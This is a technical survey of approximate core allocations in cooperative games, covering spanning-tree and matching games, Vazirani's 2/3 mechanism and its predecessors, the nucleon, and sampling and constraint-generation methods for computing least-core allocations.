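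In a spanning-tree game, towns want to connect to a supplier, and every possible link has a cost. A coalition pays for the cheapest network that connects its members to the supplier without passing through other towns. These games always have a core, and one core allocation is easy to find by building the network outward from the supplier. Each step adds the cheapest link from the network to an unconnected town and charges that town for the link.

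Suppose town 1 can connect to the supplier for 9, and towns 2 and 3 for 10 each. Links from town 1 to the other two cost 1 each, and there is no link between towns 2 and 3. The full network costs 11, and the method charges the towns 9, 1 and 1. The total charge could be higher without giving any town or pair a reason to leave. Towns 1 and 2 could connect on their own for 10, towns 1 and 3 also for 10, and towns 2 and 3 for 20. Each town is in two of these pairs, so the total charge can be at most half of their sum, which is 20. Charges of 0, 10 and 10 reach this maximum, so the towns would stay together even if the joint network cost 20 instead of 11.

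Finding this maximum is NP-hard in general, although finding a core allocation takes one pass through the links. If no town may receive money, a fast method by Zou and colleagues collects at least half of the maximum. It charges all towns but the last as before, then raises the last town's charge until some group of n − 1 towns pays exactly its own cost. The best possible charges cannot take more from the other towns than this method does, because those towns already pay their full stand-alone cost. They also cannot take more from the last town than that group of n − 1 towns pays in total. Each of these two amounts is at most the total the method collects, so the maximum is at most twice that total.

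In the example, the method raises no charges. Towns 1 and 3 already pay 10 together, so the last charge stays at 1 and the total at 11, although a total of 20 was possible.

The hardness matters less if removing a town never raises the cost for the rest, as when coalitions may route links through towns that do not take part. The maximum is then at most n/(n − 1) times c(N), so for 100 towns it exceeds c(N) by at most about 1 percent. Computing the maximum exactly is still NP-hard, but the total charged under any core allocation is close to it.

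### The closest game with a core

The two epsilons and kappa each lower the worths of all coalitions by a single rule. Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues (2026), in *On the closest balanced game*, allow a different reduction for each coalition. They keep v(N) fixed and look for the game with a nonempty core for which the sum of the squared reductions is smallest.

They proved that if x is a core allocation of this closest game v*, then

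v*(S) = min(x(S), v(S)) for every coalition S other than N.

If x gives a coalition at least its worth, that worth stays the same. Otherwise, it is lowered to what x gives the coalition. The problem is therefore to find the allocation with the smallest sum of squared positive shortfalls. In the pairs game, the three shortfalls add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when each is 1/3, which again gives the equal split.

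In their example, four companies earn 100 together. Company 1 could earn 32 alone and the other three could earn 88 without it, a total of 120. The smallest strong epsilon is 10, which lowers the worth of all 14 smaller coalitions by 10. The closest game lowers only seven of them, by between 0.53 and 10.26. Its single core allocation pays the companies 22.26, 32.64, 29.89 and 15.21.

The choice of measure changes company 1's payoff by several units. Company 1 gets 22 in the least core, because the missing 20 is split equally between it and its three rivals as a group. It gets 26.67 if kappa is as large as possible and 27 if the weak epsilon is as small as possible, because both let the rivals as a group lose more than company 1. Under the new measure, it gets nearly the same as in the least core.

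To compute the closest game, Garcia-Segador and colleagues start with all coalitions and find the allocation that minimizes the sum of squared differences between what each coalition receives and its worth. They keep the coalitions that are not overpaid, solve again, and repeat until the list stops changing. Occasionally the lists repeat in a cycle, and the method has to restart from a different list. Games with 20 players took about 14 seconds on average.

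The closest game usually has only one core allocation, so the players don't have to choose among several. In simulations with random worths, this was true of about two thirds of three-player games, 94 to 95 percent of four-player games and 99.9 percent of five-player games. The simulated worths were independent of one another and could be negative, unlike those in a market, where larger coalitions usually earn more.

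## Matching games on general graphs, 1993 to 2024

In a matching game, any two linked players may pair up, and the players need not divide into buyers and sellers. The pairs game is the smallest matching game with an empty core. Many other matching games also have empty cores, but their kappa* is always at least 2/3.

### Tennis partners and odd cycles

Benedek, Biró and colleagues (2022), in *The Complexity of Matching Games*, introduce the subject with a doubles tennis tournament, an example from Kimmo Eriksson and Johan Karlander (2001). The players in a club are the points of a network, and a link joins any two who could play together. Each link has a weight w_ij, the prize money that players i and j expect to win as a pair. A matching is a set of links that uses no player twice, and a coalition's worth is the largest total weight of any matching among its members, so a player alone earns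 nothing. Mixed doubles, where every pair has one woman and one man, is an assignment game and always has a non-empty core.

As in the assignment game, it is enough to check the linked pairs and confirm that nobody gets less than 0. The kappa of an allocation is therefore the smallest ratio of a linked pair's total payment to its weight.

Suppose five players sit in a ring, each can partner only a neighbour, and every link is worth 1. At most two pairs can form, so the group earns 2. There are five linked pairs, and each player belongs to two of them, so payments that give every pair at least 1 must add up to at least 2.5. Similarly, a ring of 2k + 1 players earns k but would need k + 1/2 to satisfy every pair. In a ring with an even number of players, taking every other link gives everyone a partner, so the group earns enough to satisfy every pair.

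An odd cycle, a closed chain with an odd number of links, does not always empty the core. Suppose two members of a trio can earn 3 together, but each can earn only 1 with the third. Payments of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 then give every pair at least what it could earn on its own. The core is empty only when members could earn more in total by splitting their time between partners than under any full-time matching. In this trio, using all three links half-time earns 2.5, less than the 3 the first pair earns full-time.

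### Vazirani's mechanism

In 1965 Michel Balinski proved that every matching problem has an optimal fractional matching in which each pair is matched fully, half or not at all. *The General Graph Matching Game* (Vazirani, 2021) uses such a matching to set the players' payments. For example, in a game with three players, Fred and Gina can win 6 together, Fred and Hugo 5, and Gina and Hugo 3.

1. Double the network. Each player gets two copies, one marked A and one marked B. Each link becomes two links of half the weight, one from the first player's A copy to the second player's B copy and one the other way round. Since A copies link only to B copies, the doubled network is an assignment game. The trio becomes a ring of six copies, with weights of 3, 1.5, 2.5, 3, 1.5 and 2.5.

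2. Solve the assignment game and its dual. The best matching of the copies takes every other link of the ring and earns 7. Undoing the doubling turns it into a plan for the original trio in which all three links run half-time. Adding up the dual values of each player's two copies gives 4 for Fred, 2 for Gina and 1 for Hugo. These values also total 7, and each pair's values add up to exactly what the pair can win.

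3. Remove the half-time links that are not needed. No player has more than two half-time links, so these links form chains and rings. As in the assignment game, one can raise every other link of a chain or an even ring and lower the rest without changing the plan's total, until each link runs full-time or not at all. Only odd rings remain.

4. Scale the dual values. A player on an odd ring of 2k + 1 players gets 2k/(2k + 1) times their dual value, and everyone else gets the full value. The multiplier is 2/3 for a trio, 4/5 for a ring of five and 6/7 for a ring of seven. Fred gets 2.67, Gina 1.33 and Hugo 0.67.

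The doubling idea comes from George Nemhauser and Leslie Trotter (1975). Péter Biró, Walter Kern and Daniël Paulusma used it in 2012 to test whether a matching game has a nonempty core.

### Why every coalition gets two thirds

The dual values of two linked players add up to at least the weight of their link, and each value is multiplied by at least 2/3. Every linked pair therefore gets at least 2/3 of the weight of its link, so every coalition gets at least 2/3 of its worth.

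The players must also earn enough to cover these payments. By duality, the plan and the dual values have the same total. The dual values of two players joined by a link in use therefore add up to exactly its weight, and a player with time to spare has a dual value of zero. So outside the odd rings, each full-time pair earns exactly what its members get, and a player without a partner gets nothing.

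On an odd ring of 2k + 1 players, let V be the total of the dual values. If player j sits out, the others can pair up with their neighbours and earn V minus player j's value. Over all 2k + 1 choices of who sits out, these earnings add up to (2k + 1)V − V = 2kV. The best choice earns at least the average, 2kV/(2k + 1), which is what the mechanism pays to the ring. In the trio, the three choices earn 6, 5 and 3, and their average, 4.67, is the sum of the three payments.

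No method can guarantee every coalition more than 2/3 of its worth in all matching games, because the pairs game, in which three players are joined by links worth 1 each, has a kappa* of exactly 2/3. A higher guarantee is possible for networks without short odd cycles. For example, if the shortest odd cycle has nine links, every coalition can be guaranteed at least 8/9 of its worth.

The mechanism can leave money undistributed. Fred and Gina win 6 by playing together, but the three payments total only 4.67. Vazirani's definition of an approximate core allows this because it requires only that the payments not exceed the group's worth. Dividing the remaining 1.33 in proportion to the payments raises them to 3.43, 1.71 and 0.86, and every pair then gets 6/7 of what it could win instead of 2/3. No division can guarantee every pair a larger share, because the best matching earns 6 and the best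 part-time plan earns 7.

The mechanism can leave money undistributed even when the core is nonempty. In one example, every pair within each of two trios has a link worth 1, and another link worth 1 joins a member of one trio to a member of the other. The six players can form three pairs, so paying everyone 1/2 is in the core. But using all six links inside the trios half-time also earns 3. If the computation returns this plan, the mechanism pays everyone 1/3 and leaves 1 undistributed. Scaling the dual values to add up to the worth of the grand coalition avoids this, but requires one more computation to find the best matching without half-time links.

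### A trio and a rich pair

The two ways of scaling can also differ when the mechanism distributes the game's full value. Suppose a graph consists of a triangle with edges of weight 1 and a separate edge of weight 100. The maximum-weight matching has weight 101, and the maximum-weight fractional matching has weight 101.5. Vazirani's mechanism pays 1/3 to each player in the triangle and 100 in total to the other two, so kappa is 2/3.

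Multiplying every dual value by 101/101.5 instead gives each member of the trio about 0.498 and the rich pair 99.51 in total. Each of the four linked pairs then gets 99.5 percent of what it could earn on its own. The trio receives 1.49 although it earns only 1, and the extra 0.49 comes from the rich pair.

Aziz and Csáji (2026) prove in *Computing the Nucleon of Matching Games* that kappa reaches its maximum only with this transfer. Suppose a game consists of separate parts, each earning some amount W and having its own kappa*, called r. The whole game's kappa* is the sum of the W's divided by the sum of the W/r's, and to reach it, each part must get exactly the whole game's kappa* times its own W/r. W/r is 1.5 for the trio and equals the pair's worth for the pair.

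| Worth of the separate pair | Kappa under the mechanism | Kappa* | Payment to the trio at kappa* | Payment to the pair at kappa* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.957 | 1.43 | 9.57 |
| 100 | 0.667 | 0.995 | 1.49 | 99.51 |

The trio's dispute is the same in every row, but the richer the pair, the smaller the share of its income needed to settle it. The pair gives up 0.49, so it would stay if it lost 1 percent of its winnings by leaving, but not if it lost a flat 0.10. Under the strong epsilon-core at its smallest epsilon, 1/3, the pair gives up nothing. The 1986 tax spared a player with a separate income in an earlier example, but it doesn't protect the pair here, because the rich players earn nothing alone.

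*The general graph matching game* (Vazirani, 2022), the journal version of the preprint, argues that an allocation in the 2/3-approximate core minimises the largest percentage gain from leaving. This is true of the guarantee across all matching games, since the pairs game allows nothing better, but not of every individual game, as the rich pair shows.

The mechanism has the advantage that money moves only within an odd ring. However, an unmatched player in the ring may receive money from all the others, and Vazirani asks how large a share one could guarantee if only a limited number of players could pay each recipient. In the assignment game, core payments require transfers only within matched pairs.

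### Who found the bound

The bound of 2/3 is much older than the mechanism. In 1993 Faigle and Kern established sharp bounds on the tax rate needed to stop coalitions from leaving a matching game, for networks with or without odd cycles. A kappa of 2/3 corresponds to a tax rate of 1/3. Kumabe and Yoshida (2024), in *Lipschitz Continuous Allocations for Optimization Games*, report that Faigle and Kern built a 2/3 allocation from the linear programme in their 1993 paper, and call Vazirani's result a rediscovery.

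Faigle and colleagues repeated the bound in their 1995 paper on the nucleon. Their algorithm finds a nucleon allocation of any matching game in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Because the nucleon's first round maximises kappa, the allocation always reaches the game's kappa*, which is at least 2/3. For the trio and the rich pair, it reaches 0.995. The 1995 algorithm therefore does at least as well as the 2021 mechanism in every matching game, and often better.

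Vazirani's journal article cites the nucleon paper for a question about computing the nucleolus but does not cite the 1993 paper. Aziz and Csáji credit Faigle and Kern with the bound.

The 2021 paper contributed a short, explicit procedure that solves one assignment problem and then multiplies each player's dual value by a number that depends only on the length of that player's ring. The 1995 algorithm instead searches for the right ratio in each of several rounds, testing each candidate by solving many matching problems and a linear programme. Vazirani also showed how the guarantee improves when odd cycles are long, and observed that all the facts behind the mechanism were available in 1971, the year of Shapley and Shubik's paper on the assignment game. Several later papers extended the mechanism to other games.

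### What the later rounds of the nucleon decide

Maximising kappa often leaves part of the division open, and here it does not determine how the rich pair splits its 99.51. The nucleon determines the split through coalitions of one rich player and two members of the trio. Each such coalition is worth 1, and its payment includes the rich player's share. The nucleon therefore makes the smaller of the two rich players' payments as large as possible, which gives them 49.75 each.

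An example from Aziz and Csáji needs three rounds. Four players stand in a line, and the links between neighbours are worth 5, 4 and 2. The best matching uses the two outer links and is worth 7.

- In the first round, the largest possible ratio is 1. Players 1 and 2 must get 5 between them, and players 3 and 4 must get 2.
- In the second round, players 1, 2 and 3 could earn 5 and get 5 plus player 3's payment. Players 1, 2 and 4 could also earn 5 and get 5 plus player 4's payment. The smaller of the two ratios is largest, at 6/5, if players 3 and 4 get 1 each.
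- In the third round, players 2 and 3 could earn 4, and players 1, 3 and 4 could earn 2. Moving money from player 1 to player 2 helps one of these coalitions and hurts the other. The ratios are equal, at 4/3, when player 1 gets 0.67 and player 2 gets 4.33.

The nucleon is therefore (0.67, 4.33, 1, 1). A line has no odd cycles, so the game has a core, and the nucleon is one of many core allocations. Aziz and Csáji also replaced the linear programmes of the 1995 algorithm with standard network methods for matchings, shortest paths and flows.

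### Several partners and several points

Firms often sign more than one contract. Xiao, Lu and Fang (2021), in *Approximate Core Allocations for Multiple Partners Matching Games*, give each player a capacity, the number of deals they can handle, and let the same two players make several deals with each other. If l is the length of the shortest odd cycle and b the smallest capacity, a kappa of

1 − 1/(l·b)

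is always possible. With one deal each and a trio in the network, this is 2/3 again. If each member of a trio can handle three deals worth 1 each, they have nine places to fill. A part-time plan makes 4.5 deals and a real one makes 4, so kappa* is 8/9, exactly the guarantee.

The proof starts from the same half-time plan as Vazirani's, but rounds it differently. The rounding alternately subtracts and adds half a deal on the links of an odd ring, starting at one player. Only that player's workload changes, falling by one deal, and the plan's value falls by that player's dual value per deal. For Fred, Gina and Hugo, starting at Hugo loses the least, because his dual value is 1, and the plan falls from 7 to 6. Together, the ring's players are due the sum of their dual values times their capacities, which is at least l·b times the smallest dual value. Starting at the player with that value therefore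 loses at most 1/(l·b) of the ring's total.

In kidney exchange, two patients whose willing donors are incompatible can swap donors, and countries can merge their pools to make more swaps possible. The patient–donor pairs are the points of the network and the countries are the players, so one player owns several points. Benedek and colleagues warn that a joint programme may break up if some countries receive fewer kidneys than they could get through a smaller one. Since kidneys cannot be split, an allocation serves as a target for each country, and any difference from the actual number of transplants can carry over to the next round as a credit.

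The 2/3 guarantee carries over to this model. If each country receives the sum of the payments that the mechanism gives its patient–donor pairs, any group of countries gets at least 2/3 of what its pooled pairs could earn. Finding the best share for a particular programme is harder. Aziz and Csáji proved that computing a nucleon allocation is NP-hard even if no country has more than three patient–donor pairs and every swap counts the same. The problem is also NP-hard when players can have up to three partners but can pair only once with each.

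Their proof adds a separate pair of players, like the one in the table above, who can earn 1 together. This leaves the original game unchanged, and by the formula for separate parts, every nucleon allocation gives the pair exactly 1 if the original game has a core and less than 1 if it does not. A fast way to compute the nucleon would therefore also determine whether the original game has a core, which is already intractable for these games. The case of at most two partners, or two patient–donor pairs per country, is still open.

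### Covering every player

*Approximate Core Allocations for Edge Cover Games* studies a cost version of the problem. Each link has a price, and a coalition buys the cheapest set of links that gives every member at least one. The set may include links to outsiders.

When three players can be linked in pairs and each link costs 1, one link covers any two players, but covering all three takes two links. The costs are the same as in the earlier example with three customers and three facilities, so stable charges recover at most 3/4 of the total cost. If the shortest odd cycle in a graph has l links, stable charges can always recover l/(l + 1) of the cost. An odd cycle has at least 3 links, so recovering 3/4 is always possible, and no higher share can be guaranteed for every graph because of the three-player example.

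In a ring with an odd number of players l, where each link is worth 1, pairing earns (l − 1)/2, while a plan that uses links part-time earns l/2. Covering every player takes (l + 1)/2 links, while the part-time plan takes l/2. The gap is 1/2 in both problems, but it is a smaller share of (l + 1)/2 than of (l − 1)/2.

| Length of the shortest odd cycle | Pairing, one deal each | Pairing, at least three deals each | Covering every player |
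|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2/3 | 8/9 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 4/5 | 14/15 | 5/6 |
| 7 | 6/7 | 20/21 | 7/8 |

### Payments that change little when the data change

All these methods assume that the value, or weight, of each link is known. In a tennis club, nobody knows exactly how much two people who have never played together would win, and a pair that plays well may hide it. Kumabe and Yoshida therefore looked for payments that change little when the weights change slightly. They measure this sensitivity as the sum of the changes in payments divided by the sum of the changes in weights.

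Small changes in link weights can cause large changes in core allocations. Suppose 101 players stand in a line and every link between neighbours is worth 1. The only core allocation pays 1 to every even-numbered player and nothing to the others. If the weights of the two end links fall to 0, the only core allocation pays 1 to players 3, 5, 7 and so on up to 99, and nothing to the others. Changing two weights by 1 each therefore changes 99 payments by 1 each, so the total change in payments is 49.5 times the total change in weights. This ratio grows with the length of the line. The least core is just as sensitive here because it coincides with the core.

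Their alternative first rounds every weight up to a grid whose values increase by a constant factor α, slightly above 1. It then goes through the links from heaviest to lightest, pairs two players whenever both are free, and gives each of them the full rounded weight of their link. Every two linked players together receive at least the weight of their link, because when the method reaches a link, either it pairs the two players or one of them already has a partner on a link at least as heavy. Since both players in a pair receive their link's rounded weight, the payments total at most 2α times the worth of the grand coalition. Scaling the payments down to that worth leaves every coalition with at least 1/(2α) of its own worth, which is close to 1/2 if α is close to 1.

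On a single grid, a tiny change in a link's weight could still move it across a grid value and alter many payments, so the method averages the payments over all positions of the grid. A heavier link changes the payments more when it crosses a grid value, but a small change in its weight is less likely to make it cross, and the two effects cancel out.

Kumabe and Yoshida prove that the response is at most 12/ε + 1 for a guaranteed share of 1/2 − ε. At ε = 0.1, every coalition gets at least 40 percent of its worth, and the response is at most 121. In the line of players, the core's response exceeds 121 only when there are more than 244 players, so in small games this guarantee gives up a large part of the coalitions' worth for little protection against a large response. It becomes useful in large games, where the response of a core allocation has no fixed limit.

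Kumabe and Yoshida also studied spanning-tree games, where the standard core allocation charges each town for the link that connects it. These charges can jump when a link's cost changes slightly. They found charges with a bounded response under which no coalition pays more than four times its own cost. The Shapley value's response is at most 2 in spanning-tree games, but in some matching games it grows at least logarithmically with the number of players.

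## Computing approximate cores when there are too many coalitions to check, 1994 to 2025

In a matching game it is enough to check the linked pairs, but most games have no such short list. A game with n players has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty coalitions, and each one puts a condition on the payments. With 100 players, checking all of the roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ conditions at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. Researchers therefore look for the worst-treated coalition without checking every coalition, or check only some of them.

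### Finding the worst-treated coalition

To test whether an allocation is in the core, the strong epsilon-core or the kappa-approximate core, it is enough to find the coalition with the strongest incentive to leave.

In a weighted voting game, for example, each player has a number of votes, and a coalition wins, earning 1, if its votes reach a quota. The coalition with the largest shortfall is the winning coalition with the lowest total payoff. Finding it is a version of the knapsack problem, which a computer can solve quickly if the vote counts are small, even with hundreds of players.

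The same search can be used to compute the best allocation. In 1981 Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver showed that a fast way to find a violated condition, or to confirm that there is none, also gives a fast way to solve the linear programme, however many conditions it has. They used the ellipsoid method, which encloses the possible solutions in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) and tests the point at its centre. If a coalition's shortfall at that point is too large, its condition rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the method encloses the rest in a smaller one.

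The converse also holds, but only if every linear function can be optimised over the same conditions. Finding one allocation that meets the conditions can be easy even when searching for a violated condition is hard. In spanning-tree games, one pass through the links gives a core allocation, but testing whether an arbitrary allocation is in the core is intractable.

### Games where the search is hard

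In *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* (1994), Deng and Papadimitriou studied games on networks, such as cities dividing the income from their highways. Each link has a weight, and a coalition earns the total weight of the links between its members. A weight can be negative, as when a road costs more than it brings in.

In these games the Shapley value gives each city half the weight of each of its links. Suppose the links have weights of 4 between cities A and B, 1 between A and C, and −3 between B and C. The three cities earn 2 together, and A gets 2.5, B gets 0.5 and C gets −1. A and B get 3 in total but could earn 4 without C, while C gets −1 but could have 0 alone. Each side is 1 short, which is half the total weight of the links between them, −2, with the sign reversed. No other division has a smaller maximum shortfall, because the two sides' shortfalls always add up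 to 2.

The Shapley value is therefore always in the least core of these games. Finding the smallest epsilon requires splitting the network in two so that the links between the parts have the lowest possible total weight. With negative weights, this is as hard as the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. Deng and Papadimitriou proved that deciding whether the core is empty and deciding whether a given allocation lies outside it are both NP-complete. One coalition with a positive shortfall proves that an allocation is outside the core, but nobody knows a comparably short proof that it is inside.

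If no weight is negative, the core is never empty, and there is a quick test of whether an allocation is in it. In this test, the income from each link can flow to either of the link's two cities, and each city can take in no more than the allocation pays it. The allocation is in the core exactly when all the income can flow to the cities, which standard network methods can check.

The least core can also be hard to compute when costs are supermodular, meaning that a newcomer adds at least as much to the cost of a large coalition as to the cost of any smaller coalition within it. Jobs sharing a machine can have such costs, because each new job can make the others wait. If every job takes an hour and the cost is the sum of the finishing times, one job costs 1, two cost 3 and three cost 6. With supermodular costs, even a close estimate of the smallest strong epsilon is NP-hard to find. *Sharing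 Supermodular Costs* (Schulz and Uhan, 2010) also shows that in one class of scheduling games, the Shapley value is quick to compute and lies in the least core, but the smallest epsilon is still NP-hard to compute. As in the highway games, one can find a least-core allocation without being able to tell quickly how unstable it is.

*Approximating the least core value and least core of cooperative games*, a later paper by Schulz and Uhan on supermodular costs, uses an approximate search that finds a coalition close to the worst one. The search gives an estimate of the smallest epsilon that is off by at most a factor of 3. It also gives charges under which no coalition pays more than its own cost plus twice the smallest epsilon. For scheduling games, the paper's 2010 preprint has a fast method that approximates the smallest epsilon as closely as desired.

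Checking whether the core of a weighted voting game is empty only requires looking for a player with a veto. But according to *On the computational complexity of weighted voting games*, deciding whether an epsilon-core is empty is hard.

| Class of game | Quick to compute | Hard to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Network games with negative links | an allocation in the least core | whether the core is empty; whether an allocation is in it; the smallest strong or weak epsilon |
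| Network games without negative links | whether an allocation is in the core | |
| Weighted voting games | whether the core is empty | whether a strong epsilon-core is empty |
| Spanning-tree games | one core allocation | whether a given allocation is in the core |
| Games with supermodular costs | the smallest weak epsilon | the smallest strong epsilon |

These results concern the worst case within each class, so a particular game may still be easy.

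### Adding coalitions one at a time

Constraint generation, also called row generation, starts with a short list of coalitions and extends it only where necessary:

1. Solve the least-core programme for the coalitions on the list.
2. Search all coalitions for the one with the largest shortfall under the resulting allocation.
3. If that shortfall is no larger than the epsilon from step 1, stop. Otherwise, add the coalition to the list and return to step 1.

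In a ring of five players, each link between neighbours is worth 1 and the whole group earns 2. Starting with the five linked pairs, the programme gives each player 0.4, with an epsilon of 0.2. The search then finds that any four players could earn 2 but get only 1.6, a shortfall of 0.4. Adding all five four-player coalitions to the list gives the equal split again, now with an epsilon of 0.4, and the search finds no larger shortfall. The procedure has used 10 of the 30 coalitions. For a ring of 101 players, the same two rounds use 202 coalitions out of about 2.5 × 10³⁰.

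Stopping early still gives a range for the smallest epsilon. The epsilon from step 1 is a lower bound, because the programme leaves out some of the conditions, and the shortfall from step 2 is an upper bound, because another allocation might do better. After the first round in the ring of five, the bounds were 0.2 and 0.4.

*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) compares constraint generation with the ellipsoid method, which has a guaranteed running time but is slow in practice. Constraint generation has no such guarantee in general, but it has one when every coalition earns either 0 or 1 and adding members never lowers a coalition's earnings. In that case, only the minimal winning coalitions matter, meaning those that earn 1 but would earn 0 if any member left. If each search finds the worst-treated coalition, the procedure needs at most one more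 search than the number of minimal winning coalitions missing from the initial list, a number that can be enormous.

Step 2 is still hard, but it is one optimisation problem instead of 2ⁿ separate checks. In a travelling-salesman game, it becomes a routing problem in which a driver chooses which players to visit, collects their charges and pays for the distance. The players on the most profitable tour form the coalition that overpays the most. Drechsel and Kimms (2010), in *Computing core allocations in cooperative games with an application to cooperative procurement*, solved games with 150 players who buy supplies together. *The collaborative berth allocation problem with row-generation algorithms for stable cost allocations* applies the method to port terminals that share berths and cranes, and computes the nucleolus as well as core allocations.

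### Sampling coalitions

Constraint generation requires knowing what any coalition could earn, and this information is often unavailable. In *Learning Cooperative Games*, Balcan, Procaccia and Zick (2015) give the example of a department head who wants to divide bonuses so that no group of employees is underpaid. She would need to know what every subset of her staff could have earned without the others. They argue that this lack of information is a greater obstacle in practice than the computation.

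One method uses only the worths of a sample of coalitions drawn at random from some distribution. It finds the payments to players with the smallest total that give every sampled coalition at least its worth. These payments are probably stable, meaning that a new coalition drawn from the same distribution gets at least its worth with probability at least 1 − δ. The method can fail, with a small probability Δ, if the sample is unrepresentative. The necessary sample size grows only polynomially with the number of players and 1/δ, and with the logarithm of 1/Δ.

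The guarantee is possible because an allocation is only n numbers, one payment for each player. *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* (2019) makes this precise with a measure of how many coalitions an allocation can fit in arbitrary ways, which is at most n. Payments that satisfy every coalition in a sample much larger than n are therefore unlikely to fail many other coalitions.

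The total payment T from the sample is never more than B, the smallest total that satisfies every coalition, because the sample imposes fewer conditions. If the core is empty, T may exceed v(N), and someone has to cover the difference. Scaling the payments down to a total of v(N) instead gives a newly sampled coalition at least a share v(N)/T of its worth, with probability at least 1 − δ. This share is at least kappa*, which equals v(N)/B, so the sample gives an upper bound on kappa* but cannot show that kappa* is high.

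Eric Balkanski, Umar Syed and Sergei Vassilvitskii independently obtained similar results for cost sharing. In *Statistical Cost Sharing* (2017) they also proved that, in general, no method based on samples can guarantee that the core is satisfied, even approximately.

Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, extended the method to the least core. They solve the least-core programme for a sample of coalitions and show that, with a probability of at least 1 − Δ, at most a share δ of coalitions is short by more than the game's smallest epsilon. The sample size they need is of the order of

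(n + log(1/Δ)) / δ².

For 100 players, a δ of 5 percent and a Δ of 1 percent, the required sample is about 42,000 coalitions times an unspecified constant. Halving δ quadruples the sample. A second bound depends on n only through its logarithm if each coalition may be short by a little more, but it grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest worth. If some coalition earns nothing, as single players do in the pairs game, that ratio is infinite and the bound is useless.

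Yan and Procaccia proved that the nucleolus does not allow a similar shortcut, because approximating it for most coalitions can take on the order of 2^(n/3) samples, or about 10 billion for 100 players. They tested both results on three games small enough to solve exactly, in which the players are the 10 to 14 features of a data set and a coalition's worth is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only its features. Sampling a small fraction of the coalitions was enough to satisfy the least-core conditions for almost all of them, but most coalitions failed the nucleolus conditions even with larger samples.

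Harris and colleagues combined sampling with the step-by-step search by using random coalitions as the search step of the ellipsoid method. This takes about n²/δ samples in total, ignoring logarithms, which is fewer than n/δ² when δ is below 1/n. They also tested constraint generation on dividing credit among the web pages that a language model used to answer a question. With 32 pages, there are over 4 billion coalitions, and finding the worth of one takes two calls to the model. On one data set, Yan and Procaccia's method used 8,192 calls, and constraint generation with a random search reached the same epsilon with a median of about 2,200. Using the model to propose coalitions that got too little credit cut this to between 64 and 145 calls, usually with a somewhat higher epsilon.

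### Coalitions that a sample misses

None of these guarantees limits the shortfall of a rare coalition. Suppose 100 players earn 100 together, and any smaller coalition earns 0.5 per member, plus 9 if it includes both player 1 and player 2. Paying everyone 1 leaves fewer than one in a trillion coalitions with less than they could earn alone, because any group of 18 or more gets enough. However, players 1 and 2 get 2 between them and could earn 10 by leaving together. This division is probably stable for any realistic δ, but its kappa is 0.2. The game's core is not empty, since it includes the division that pays these two players 5 each and splits the rest equally.

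A uniform sample of coalitions misses such pairs because most coalitions of 100 players have between 40 and 60 members. Real departures are more likely to start in small groups, whose members know one another and can agree on a plan. Yan and Procaccia point out that the analyst can choose the distribution, so one remedy is to sample small coalitions more often. Balcan and colleagues instead use the coalitions that have already formed, assuming that future ones will resemble them. If all the observed coalitions were pairs, the payments are likely to be stable against pairs. But changing the payments can make new coalitions worth forming, and the guarantee does not cover those.

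A few coalitions can greatly affect the smallest epsilon, as an example by Harris and colleagues shows. Twenty players form two teams of ten, and a coalition earns 1 if it includes all of team A. Paying everything to team A is then stable. If a coalition that includes all of team B also earns 1, the worths of only 1,023 of the million or so coalitions change, about 0.1 percent. But the smallest epsilon rises from 0 to 1/2, because each team could now earn the whole 1 by itself. Harris and colleagues prove that errors in the worths change the smallest epsilon by at most their weighted average, using the balanced weights, scaled to add up to 1, that make this average largest. An error in a rare coalition can therefore have a large effect if that coalition has a large weight.

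Another approach is to sample allocations instead of coalitions. *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (Camacho, Gonçalves-Dosantos and Sánchez-Soriano, 2025) maximises randomly chosen weighted sums of the payments over the core. Each solution is a corner of the core, and any mixture of corners is also in the core. Every allocation the method accepts is therefore stable, though it may reject some stable ones. The method needs a non-empty core, and each linear programme includes all 2ⁿ − 1 conditions.

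### Adjusting payments without a linear programme

A sampled linear programme is slow to solve when the sample is large. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2024) therefore adjusts the payments using a few coalitions at a time. Its simplest method starts with a target epsilon and a division of the money. If a coalition's shortfall exceeds epsilon by d, the method splits d equally among the coalition's members. It then takes d back from all players so that the payments again add up to v(N) and none is negative.

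In the pairs game with a target of 1/3, suppose player 1 starts with everything. Players 2 and 3 could earn 1 together but have nothing, so they need 2/3 more to meet the target. The first correction gives each of them 1/3, then takes 2/9 from all three players to bring the total back to 1, which leaves 0.78, 0.11 and 0.11. The next correction gives 0.63, 0.19 and 0.19. Each correction removes a third of the remaining distance to the equal split.

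This method converges to an allocation in the epsilon-core if there is one, but it has to go through all the coalitions in turn. A second version uses random batches of coalitions. The third, called Core Lagrangian, also looks for the smallest epsilon, by penalizing shortfalls and adjusting the penalty, epsilon and the payments together.

Gemp and colleagues tested this third version on 2,500 weighted voting games with 100 players. They gave it the same computing time as Yan and Procaccia's method, which solved linear programmes with 500 to 16,000 sampled coalitions. On average, Core Lagrangian found payments with a smaller maximum shortfall, but the linear programme sometimes did better when the quota was close to half the expected total votes.

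The maximum shortfall in this comparison is an estimate from 50,000 sampled coalitions, and its accuracy depends on the sampling method. A coalition drawn uniformly from 100 voters holds about half the votes, so it almost never reaches a quota of 90 percent. In such a game, a uniform sample would show no shortfall for any allocation, although paying voters in proportion to their votes leaves some winning coalitions short by nearly 0.1.

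They also used the method to study what makes games unstable. In 32-player network games similar to the highway games, the smallest epsilon was highest when the weights varied widely and each pair had a link with probability between 0.4 and 0.7. In the largest game, the 1,000 players were human judgments about which of two chatbot answers was better. They used this game to test how well the payments identified useful data, not how stable they were, and the Shapley value did better than the least core.

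### Checking only the smallest and largest coalitions

The farmers studied by Besson Niebles and colleagues in 2025 worried only about coalitions of one farmer and of all farmers but one. Checking just these coalitions gives the semicore, which H. Peyton Young introduced in 1994. With 100 farmers, there are 200 conditions to check.

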